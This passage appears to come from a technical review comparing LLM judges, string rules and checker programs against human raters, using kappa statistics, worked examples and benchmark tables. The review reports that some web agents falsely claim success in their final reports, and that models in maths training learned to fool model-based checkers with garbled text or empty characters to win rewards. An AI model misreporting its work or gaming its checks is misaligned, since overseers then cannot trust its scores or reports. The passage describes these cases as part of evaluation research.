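Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance. They assume that "A", "B" and "tie" are about equally common, so that two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, and conclude that 80% to 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. That conclusion is wrong, because 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require a chance level of 71%, which is far too high for balanced labels. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, rather than raising it as the paper claims.

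A better explanation is that the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, while kappa seems to include them. The 2023 results allow a rough check if we assume that all possible verdicts are equally common.

| Raters compared, first turn | Agreement | Chance level | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, without ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 and a person, with ties | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
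| Two people, without ties | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Two people, with ties | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |

Correcting for chance lowers agreement from 0.85 to 0.70, and including ties lowers it to 0.49, almost exactly the value Norman and colleagues report. Ties therefore account for more than half of the gap.

Their JudgeBench figures suggest that the judges' own ties also affect kappa. No JudgeBench label is a tie, so 96.4% agreement should give Gemini 3.1 Pro a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported value is 0.841. Gemini would get that value if about 5% of its verdicts were ties or unreadable, and kappa included them but the agreement rate did not. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 has lower agreement than Gemini but a higher kappa.

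A kappa of 0.48 is about the level of agreement between people on these questions. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) calculated a kappa of 0.49 among three of the MT-Bench raters on 120 comparisons. By that standard, most of the 21 judges come close to human agreement on MT-Bench, and the low kappas mainly reflect how often people disagree about which reply is better.

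### From 0.84 to below zero

MT-Bench covers one kind of task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 datasets, with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled, into JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench. They gave 11 models the human raters' original instructions where these were available. GPT-4o had the joint highest average kappa, at 0.28, but the scores behind that average varied very widely.

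| What people judged | GPT-4o's kappa | One person's kappa with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply follows an instruction (LLMBar, ordinary pairs) | 0.84 | not available |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent (QAGS) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Which reply follows an instruction (LLMBar, misleading pairs) | 0.58 | not available |
| Which reasoning strategy a text uses | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Replies in conversations about set topics (Topical Chat) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
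| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On the misleading LLMBar pairs, GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 to 0.58, and the weaker Mixtral 8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. A judge validated only on ordinary pairs could therefore fail badly when a chatbot writes polished but wrong replies.

On the safety conversations, all six models with reliable output had negative kappas. Bavaresco and colleagues partly attribute this to the models' safety training, which makes them refuse some prompts or explain themselves when asked for a label. They replaced each unusable output with a random label, which lowers agreement but only pulls kappa towards 0, so refusals alone can't explain a value of −0.24. The models must have tended to give the opposite verdict from human raters, or the labels may have been reversed somewhere in the data.

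All the models also correlated more closely with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, but the two groups mostly rated different datasets, so the tasks could account for the difference. When Narayanan compared both groups on the same news summaries, the judge agreed with the experts far more than with the crowdworkers, so rater expertise alone predicts agreement poorly.

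Agreement was also higher on text written by people than on text written by machines, which includes chatbot replies. Here too, the datasets differ in other ways, so who wrote the text may not be the cause of the difference.

### Answers checked against a reference

Agreement is much higher when people and judges compare short answers with the same reference. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about web pages, company documents and technical problems. Three trained annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. They first had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801.

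| Judge | Average kappa with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.786 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |

The judge's size and general ability mattered less than one might expect. Qwen 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, agreed with the annotators slightly more than GPT-4o did. With a reference answer, the judge mostly has to recognise whether two texts mean the same thing, and many models can do that. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.786 here, far above its 0.283 on JudgeBench, where it had to work out which of two answers to a difficult question was right.

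Han and colleagues sort the judges in two steps. The first requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, which 36 of the 54 judges reached. Correlation doesn't detect consistent harshness, so it isn't enough on its own. In their example, a judge that always scores about 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

The second step compares the judge's kappa with the kappas between annotators:

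z = (judge's average kappa − people's average kappa) / standard deviation of people's kappas

A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". The test put 23 judges in the first group and four in the second, so half of the 54 reached the top tier. The cut-off is fragile because three annotators produce only three kappas for calculating the standard deviation. If those kappas happen to be nearly equal, even a tiny difference in the judge's kappa gives a large z.

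### What goes with high agreement

LLM judges agree with human raters most on tasks where the correct verdict follows from material the judge is given, such as a reference answer, an explicit instruction or the source of a summary. Agreement is lower when the judge has to supply specialist knowledge or guess at people's taste. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model's ratings of how engaging a text was correlated only weakly with human ratings.

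LLM judges also agree with people more often when the chatbots being compared differ widely in quality. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar ability to almost 100% for the most unequal pairs. The average therefore depends on which chatbots are in the test. A shop comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%, even if the judge agreed well with people in a test that included a weak chatbot such as LLaMA-13B.

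LLM judges tend to do well where people agree with each other, but not always. On reasoning strategies, human raters agreed perfectly with the group, but GPT-4o's kappa was 0.42. High human agreement shows that the task has a stable answer, but the judge may lack the skill to find it.

Agreement can also differ between criteria in the same rubric. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models rated the colour of skin lesions in photographs acceptably but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies offering emotional support to young LGBT people, every model judged sensitivity well, but none was good enough on four of the ten criteria. Developers who validate only the overall score can miss that the judge is unreliable on one criterion.

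### The alternative annotator test

The shop can't tell from a kappa of 0.6 alone whether a judge can replace its raters. Calderon and colleagues propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge matches a group of people about as well as one of the group's own members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the rater left out.
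3. Calculate J, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and H, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Equal results count towards both.
4. Test whether J is significantly greater than H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a judge.
5. Repeat the process for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Accept the judge if it passes against at least half of the raters.

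Suppose three members of the shop's staff label a reply pass, pass and fail, and the judge passes it. When the third person is left out, the other two agree with the judge and not with the third person, so the judge wins. When the first person is left out, the remaining labels are pass and fail. The judge and the first person each match only the pass, so the item counts towards both J and H.

Now suppose that over 100 replies the judge does better than one staff member on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. J is 0.88 and H is 0.92. For each reply, let d be 1 if the person did better, −1 if the judge did better and 0 if they were equal. The average of d is 0.04, its standard deviation s is 0.448, and the test statistic is

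t = (average of d − ε) / (s / √n)

| Allowance ε | t | p-value | Judge passes against this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.57 | 0.0003 | yes |
| 0.1 | −1.34 | 0.09 | no |

The judge did slightly worse than the person but passes with the larger allowance. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to hire. The test is therefore most lenient where people's knowledge is most valuable, so a hospital or law firm might reasonably choose an allowance below 0.2.

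The test can lead to a different conclusion than raw agreement. Six models labelled how two words were related, choosing from 16 categories. GPT-4o matched the crowdworkers' majority label only 38% of the time but passed, because the crowdworkers agreed with each other on just 33% of items. On MT-Bench it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed against every rater, even with an allowance of 0.2. None of the other five models passed on MT-Bench either.

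Failing the test is weak evidence that a judge is worse than people. Each MT-Bench rater in the test had labelled only about 82 items, and most items had two raters, so with one left out, only a single noisy label remained for comparison. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their test is less likely to accept any judge when people often disagree. Across all prompting methods, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt usually helped, and two models then passed on a set of rated news summaries where none had passed without the examples.

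### A test for changing groups of raters

In many projects, different people label different items, so there is no fixed rater to leave out. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, describe a version that ignores who gave each label. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's. If the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of R, and the mixed labels have an alpha of M, the judge can lower agreement by up to

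allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − R)

The judge may lower alpha by at most 0.04 when the raters' alpha is 0.6, and by at most 0.01 when it is 0.9. The judge passes if the drop stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the random samples.

Omar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew whether each judge was more accurate than the human raters. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the better judges and less than 5% of the worse ones. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges.

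They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. A majority vote over several prompts raised the number of passes to 83, or 41%. Using each judge's best prompt raised it to 95, or 47%, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the prompt using the same labels as the test, which gave each judge several chances to pass.

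The task mattered more than the model in several cases. Every judge passed when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion or one about loneliness. On the loneliness data, the human labels had an alpha of 0.90, and the best mixed set reached 0.61. That 0.61 overstates how well the judge agreed with people, because two of the three labels in each mixed set are human. If alpha is roughly the average agreement over the three pairs of labels, the judge's own agreement with a person was about 0.47.

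One image dataset included correct answers, so the test's results could be checked against them. People averaged 94% accuracy on it. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when an item has one right answer. However, comparing a judge with human labels can't reveal a misconception that the judge and the people share.

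### When raters legitimately differ

Some replies, such as "You have a month", have no single correct verdict. Norman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Guerdan and others on this problem, which is called rating indeterminacy.

Suppose that either verdict is defensible for 20 of 100 replies, and that staff choose between pass and fail on those 20 at random. A judge that gets the other 80 right will agree with the staff on about 90 replies, however it scores these 20. A judge that passes all 20 and one that fails all 20 would therefore have about the same agreement with staff, but the pass rates they report for the chatbot would differ by 20 percentage points. Letting raters mark both verdicts as acceptable would show which disagreements are real errors, but the shop would still have to decide how to count such replies.

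Agreement rates can also mislead when each person has a clear view but groups of people disagree. Suppose 60% of customers prefer a long reply to "30 days" and 40% prefer the short one. Two random customers agree 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the long reply agrees with a random customer 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible, but someone who sees only its verdicts could conclude that every customer wants the long reply.

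Omar and colleagues simulated a similar case with a larger and a smaller group of raters. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but judges that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group made up a large majority of the pool. If the groups are known, they suggest testing the judge within each one. If not, they offer a stricter test that also rejects a judge if it makes the labels much more consistent than people's own.

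The same concern applies to the four "super-consistent" models in *Judge's Verdict*. Han and colleagues can't tell whether these judges find the correct score more reliably than individual people or ignore details on which people reasonably differ. The extra consistency is probably useful when the answer is a fact in a company document, but when customers are choosing a tone of voice, it may mean the judge has reduced their different preferences to one.

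When human raters barely agree with each other, even a pass is hard to interpret. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the raters' alpha was below 0.1, because it could hardly lower agreement that was already near zero. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level, so those labels need improvement before anyone can use them to validate a judge.

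## String matching and LLM judges tested on the same replies

A string rule tested on easy questions can look better than a judge tested on hard ones. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to run both on the same replies and check both against the same labels.

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of string matching and automatic judges with human grading. It used questions from NQ-open, a set of real Google searches with short reference answers. String matching underrated every model. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored nearly 60 percentage points higher under human grading when its prompt included no example answers. More than half of the string-matching errors were rejections of answers that meant the same as a reference. The automatic judges of the time were a reasonable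 substitute in some cases, but they often missed invented details in long answers.

### 400 trivia questions

Thakur and colleagues released their trivia study in 2024 and published it at a workshop in July 2025. Nine models answered the same 400 questions, and 11 LLM judges and two string rules, exact match and containment match, scored the answers. Each model's prompt included five example questions with short answers, which helps the string rules because the models then add few extra words to their own answers.

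| Scorer | Scott's pi with people |
|---|---|
| One person, against the majority of three | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 |
| Containment match | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 |
| Exact match | about 0.32 |

On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, exact match scored about 64 points below people. Its agreement also varied more from model to model than any other scorer's, probably because only some models added words around their answers.

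The three best judges were much closer to the human raters than either string rule was. But containment match did better than the judge based on Llama 3 8B, even though that judge agreed with the raters on more than 80% of answers. Replacing a string rule with a small LLM judge could therefore make the scores worse.

### Why containment match still ranked the models correctly

Containment match ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (Spearman 0.99). The best Llama judges agreed with people far more often on single answers, but their rankings of the models were slightly further from people's. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of nine lowers the correlation to 0.98.

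Containment match preserved the ranking of the models because it was consistently too strict. When error rates are similar for every model, the gaps between scores shrink but their order stays the same. The nine models also ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps between them were too large for moderate errors to reverse.

Errors that vary between models are more serious. The judge based on Gemma 2B scored some models higher than people did and others much lower. A string rule can have the same problem if models word their replies differently. For example, the phrase rule in *XSTest* missed most of Mistral's refusals.

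### Lenient judges and vague answers

Thakur and colleagues describe each judge's errors with two numbers. The judge gives the right verdict with probability Pc. Otherwise, it outputs "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the answer. It follows that

share of wrong answers passed = (1 − Pc) × P₊

share of right answers failed = (1 − Pc) × (1 − P₊)

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the published estimates.

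| Judge | Pc | P₊ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Most of the judges were lenient. JudgeLM 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, was the exception and marked about a quarter of the correct answers wrong.

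The paper also reports that the judges closest to the human raters made more false negatives than false positives. Under the two formulas, this happens only if the share of correct answers exceeds P₊. For Llama 3 70B, more than 90% of the answers would have to be correct, which is very unlikely because even the best of the nine models got only 91.5% right. That judge's leniency estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with its error counts.

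The judges were worst at recognizing that nearly right answers were faulty. Thakur and colleagues sorted the faults in 900 answers from a Llama 7B model by type and calculated how many faulty answers of each type the two judges rejected.

| Fault in the answer | GPT-4 Turbo rejected | Llama 3 70B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong person or thing | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Names too many | 90.1% | 90.1% |
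| Names too few | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Not specific enough | 33.9% | 23.3% |

One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. The answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" is not specific enough, because it leaves out the numbers of the last three. Both string rules would fail this answer unless the list of references included it, while the judges are lenient with underspecified answers like this one.

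Some judges also made mistakes that a string rule can't make. The researchers replaced the models' answers with dummy ones and found that many judges marked some answers wrong even though they were copied word for word from the reference list. When the answer to every question was "Yes" or "Sure", some judges marked a significant number correct, and Llama 2 70B did especially badly. The judges did better when the answer just repeated the question. The researchers suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may grade one of the reference answers instead. These judges are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

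### Rule-based and model-based checkers for maths

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct maths answers, so they have to score huge numbers of answers. Most use a rule-based checker, a program with hand-written rules for recognising equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these checkers on answers to problems from four datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed with human verdicts on 1,000 examples with a kappa of 0.93.

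All three checkers had precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%, and it fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. A rule-based checker may reject a correct answer written in a different form from the reference, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours" or 90° for 0.5π. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, one checker's recall was 47%.

Recall was also lower on the answers of stronger models. The researchers attribute this to the hardest problems, which only these models solve and which tend to have complicated answers. A rule-based checker can therefore understate a strong model's lead over a weak one, because it rejects a larger share of the strong model's correct answers.

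Huang and colleagues gave several small language models the answers that one rule-based checker had not passed. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passed 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it passed were correct. A smaller model trained for checking passed 86% of the correct ones, and 90% of the answers it passed were correct.

However, model-based checkers can be easy to fool. Empty characters or garbled text in a wrong answer could make every checker that wrote out its reasoning accept it. In some training runs, the model being trained learned such tricks and was rewarded for wrong answers. Checkers that gave only a verdict were harder to fool.

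Other comparisons also find that rule-based checkers err mainly by rejecting correct answers. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most of these rejections to differences in language, format and notation. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker passed 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash marked correct, while a trained model passed 78.7%. No person labelled these answers, so some of the disagreements may be due to Gemini's errors. The gap was smaller in economics, where many questions are multiple-choice, than in physics and engineering.

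But a rule's high precision depends on how its developers wrote it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a rule-based checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. Such a tolerance is harmless for a measured length but wrong for a count of the integers that satisfy a condition.

### 1,302 web-agent runs

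An agent's run is harder to score than a trivia answer, because success can depend on every page the agent visited and every change it made. *AgentRewardBench* has 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from each run and judged whether it succeeded. In a sample of runs reviewed by two experts, the two agreed 89.3% of the time.

The researchers compared the experts' labels with the benchmarks' official rules and with 12 LLM judges. The table gives the results for the rules and three of the judges.

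| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, a judge from earlier work | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The GPT-4o judge was the most precise of the 12 judges, but about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. The official rules were more precise than the GPT-4o judge but missed 44% of the successes.

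The rules for WebArena and its visual counterpart, VisualWebArena, check web addresses, page contents and images as well as strings, so not all of these errors come from string matching. In one clear string-matching error, an agent had to name the national park closest to Maine's largest city. It answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the rule failed it because the answer had to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

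On AssistantBench, which scores answers by the words they share with the reference, the rules were less precise than the GPT-4o judge, at 25% compared with 77.8%. These figures come from very few runs, because the benchmark has just 33 tasks and agents rarely succeed on it. They fit the earlier evidence that a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one.

The next table shows the success rates that each scorer gave the agents on WebArena.

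| Agent | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules were stricter with some agents than with others, whereas containment match was equally strict with all of them on the trivia questions. The success rate the rules reported was 56% of the true rate for Claude but 89% for Qwen, so they ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. The judge made the same ranking error because it was especially lenient with Qwen. The percentages imply 78 tasks for each of these agents, so Qwen led by only three tasks under the rules and two under the judge, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by seven.

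### What each scorer would report for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time

Precision and recall are enough for a rough estimate of the success rate that a scorer would report:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

For 100 runs by an agent that truly succeeds in 40 of them, the figures from *AgentRewardBench* give these results:

| | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed, out of 40 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
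| Failures passed, out of 60 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Reported success rate | 26.7% | 47.6% |

The rules report about 13 points too little and the judge about 8 points too much.

This assumes that precision stays the same for every agent. Precision normally rises with the success rate, because there are fewer failures to pass by mistake. Experts passed roughly 27% of the runs on the three largest benchmarks. If the false positive rate stays the same instead, the rules report about 25% and the judge about 41%. The judge's total is almost right only because the seven successes it misses nearly cancel out the eight failures it passes.

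In a real case close to 40%, GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of WebArena tasks. The rules gave a success rate of 25.6% and the judge gave 50.0%, which is nearer to the estimate with constant precision.

### False reports of success

Many judges read the agent's own account of its work, and that account can be wrong. One task in *AgentRewardBench* asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. In another run, the agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

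In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied LLM judges on live websites, where scoring rules are hard to maintain because the pages keep changing. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites. At least two people labelled every run by six agents, and a third settled disagreements.

An existing judge from the WebVoyager benchmark reads the agent's screenshots and its final report. These reports often contained false claims, which led the judge to pass many failed runs. The researchers' own judge, WebJudge, ignores the final report and works in three steps:

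1. It lists the requirements that the agent must meet.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

| Judging method | Agreement with people, using GPT-4o | Using o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 73.9% | 78.7% |
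| Last screenshot and list of actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The methods differ in which screenshots the judge receives, as well as in whether it ignores the final report. WebVoyager's judge receives every screenshot, and its agreement with people fell as runs became longer, so selecting screenshots probably also helped.

False reports may have contributed to the success rates of almost 90% that developers had announced on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, four of the six agents succeeded only about 30% of the time. WebVoyager's easier tasks explain part of the difference, since a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

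WebJudge overestimated all six agents when it used GPT-4o, by 7.8 points on average, and underestimated all six when it used o4-mini, by 3.8 points on average.

Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the runs in *AgentRewardBench*. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, almost as high as the official rules', but it also underestimated agents about as badly as the rules did. It gave Claude a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena, compared with 30.8% from the rules and 55.1% from the experts. On average, WebJudge's success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points, while the rules' differed by 9.8.

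WebJudge agreed less with human labels on other data than on Online-Mind2Web, where its 83.7% agreement about the Operator agent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), its kappa was 0.44 on one set of runs and 0.26 on another. On the same two sets, WebVoyager's judge scored 0.31 and 0.13, and the paper's own new judge scored 0.64 and 0.58.

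### Strict and lenient judges in 2026

The common pattern is that fixed rules miss successes and LLM judges pass failures. Results with newer judges follow it less reliably. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human labels for 931 runs by phone agents. For 205 runs on the AndroidWorld benchmark, they compared three judges with the official program, which checks the final state of the phone. People counted 78 of these runs as successes. The published percentages imply the following counts:

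| Scorer | Successes missed, out of 78 | Failures passed, out of 127 | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 38.0% |
| Official program | 10 | 1 | 33.7% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 5 | 11 | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 19 | 4 | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B judge | 5 | 18 | 44.4% |

The official program made the fewest errors, and it missed far fewer successes than the rules for web agents did, probably partly because it checks what the agent changed on the phone and depends less on how the agent worded an answer. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the program, while the other two judges were lenient.

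A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions and on what it is shown. Across all 931 runs, GPT-5-mini recognised 95.5% of successes with one judging method and 75.2% with another. The second method showed it only the last screenshot, along with a list of items on the screen and a summary of the run. Some judges marked runs as failures because they relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier.

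Wang, Gu and colleagues used 30 judges to rank 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, then compared each ranking with the one based on human labels. Judges with a higher F1, which combines precision and recall, produced rankings closer to the human-based one, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between precision alone and ranking quality was 0.00.

LLM judges also err in both directions when they score conversations. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange messages with a simulated user, receive images and use tools such as a calendar or a shopping cart. Three experts independently labelled 100 of these conversations and passed 44 by majority vote. The average kappa between the experts was 0.78. Four LLM judges used the same rubric.

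| Judge | Successes missed, out of 44 | Failures passed, out of 56 | Total passed | Kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 3 | 10 | 51 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 2 | 34 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 9 | 46 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 2 | 28 | 0.58 |

Gemini's total is closest to the experts' 44, although it misjudged 16 conversations. Qwen made the fewest errors, but the researchers chose Claude as their main judge because they would rather miss a success than pass a failure. All the judges had instructions to trust tool call results but not the agent's claims. This may have helped Claude and GPT-5.4 reject almost every failure, but Qwen and Gemini still passed about one in six failures.

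GPT-5.4 was also too strict in *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents with 128 human-labelled runs, while every other judge was too lenient.

Agreement can be very high when the task comes with specific criteria. The judge in *iPrefBench* (2026) checks each requirement that a phone agent must meet. Its final verdicts matched people's on 97 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.94. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), judges matched people on 88% to 97% of web-agent results, depending on the measure. The researchers sampled equal numbers of results that the judge had passed and failed, so a lopsided sample can't explain the high agreement.

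LLM judges are still weak at scoring partly correct work. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists scored agents' runs, giving each rubric item 0, 1 or 2 points. An LLM judge gave the same score on 91.8% of 1,080 items, and its most common error was to give 2 points where the psychologists gave 1. The trivia judges had similar trouble with answers that were not specific enough.

Some questions about a run are also much harder to answer than whether it succeeded. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided long computer tasks into steps and intermediate goals, and had people label each step. The table compares their best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning, with a second human reviewer. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels.

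| Question about each step | Second reviewer, macro-F1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it complete the goal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Does it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the goal possible at all? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

People marked the goal as impossible in 15.3% of cases, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. Turning off the judge's reasoning raised this to 9.7%. The judge may therefore give the wrong score to an agent that correctly stops because a task can't be done.

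### Programs that are not strict

A program that follows fixed instructions can still be imprecise. *VeriCUA* (2026) compares check programs that a model writes for each task with an LLM judge that reads screenshots.

| Environment | Judge's recall | Programs' recall | Judge's false positive rate | Programs' false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 69.7% | 84.8% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
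| OSWorld (desktop) | 75.0% | 78.1% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 60.0% | 72.5% | 24.8% | 21.7% |

The model-written programs passed more successful runs than the judge did in all three environments, the opposite of the result from the web-agent runs. But they also passed about as many failed runs as the judge. On AndroidWorld, they passed 16.9% of failed runs, while the official program in the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues passed less than 1%. The two studies used different runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that model-written programs need the same testing as judges.

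Even a sound check of the final state can miss faults in how the agent got there. Ma and colleagues scored runs from 0 to 1 by how closely the final records matched the expected ones. Among runs by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that scored at least 0.8, the Claude Sonnet judge marked about half as failures, mostly for ignored instructions, wrong information or unwanted changes. People did not label the runs in this comparison. Some of these verdicts are probably mistakes, since the same judge also failed 12 of the 44 good conversations in the human-labelled sample.

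## Combining the scorers and correcting the remaining error

String rules tend to fail good replies, while LLM judges more often pass bad ones, so developers can use each kind of scorer where the other is weak. They can estimate the size of the remaining errors from a sample of human labels, and sometimes use those labels to correct the pass rate.

### Answers in a fixed format

The shop could have its chatbot end each reply with a line such as "Return period: 30 days" and hide that line from customers. A program then reads the number and compares it with 30. The chatbot can still tell the customer "You have a month" without causing a false negative. But a reply that omits the line fails even when its advice is right. And if the chatbot writes 30 in the line but "60 days" in the message, the reply passes because the program checks only the line.

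Another option is to leave the chatbot unchanged and have an LLM extract the return period in days from each reply. The LLM outputs "none" or "several" if the reply doesn't give exactly one period. A program then compares the output with the reference answer. If the prompt counts a month as 30 days, the correct values for the four example replies are 30, 30, 60 and 30, which give the same verdicts as the staff gave. The LLM isn't given the reference answer, so it can't reject the shop's policy because it predicted a different one. It can still extract the wrong value, such as 30 from "Not 30 days but 60".

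### Exact match first, then a judge

In a cascade, a cheap scorer handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one:

1. A program normalises the reply and compares it with each reference answer.
2. If the reply equals a reference, it passes, and the program doesn't call the judge.
3. Otherwise, the judge receives the question, the reference answers and the reply, and its verdict is final.

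Let r and f be the string rule's recall and false positive rate, and t and g the judge's recall and false positive rate on the replies that the rule did not pass. Then

combined recall = r + (1 − r) × t

combined false positive rate = f + (1 − f) × g

A cascade therefore corrects many of the rule's false negatives, but it keeps the rule's false positives and adds the judge's. Exact match is a safe first step because its f is close to 0, but containment match is unsafe because it would pass "Not 30 days but 60" without sending it to the judge.

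In Huang and colleagues' tests of maths checkers, rules accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and a small model accepted 86% of the correct answers that one set of rules had missed. Combining them in a cascade would raise recall to about 98% (0.86 + 0.14 × 0.86), but about one in ten of the answers the model accepted was wrong.

Exact match also prevents an error that Thakur and colleagues found, in which LLM judges rejected answers copied word for word from the reference list. It saves judge calls too, but only if many replies match exactly.

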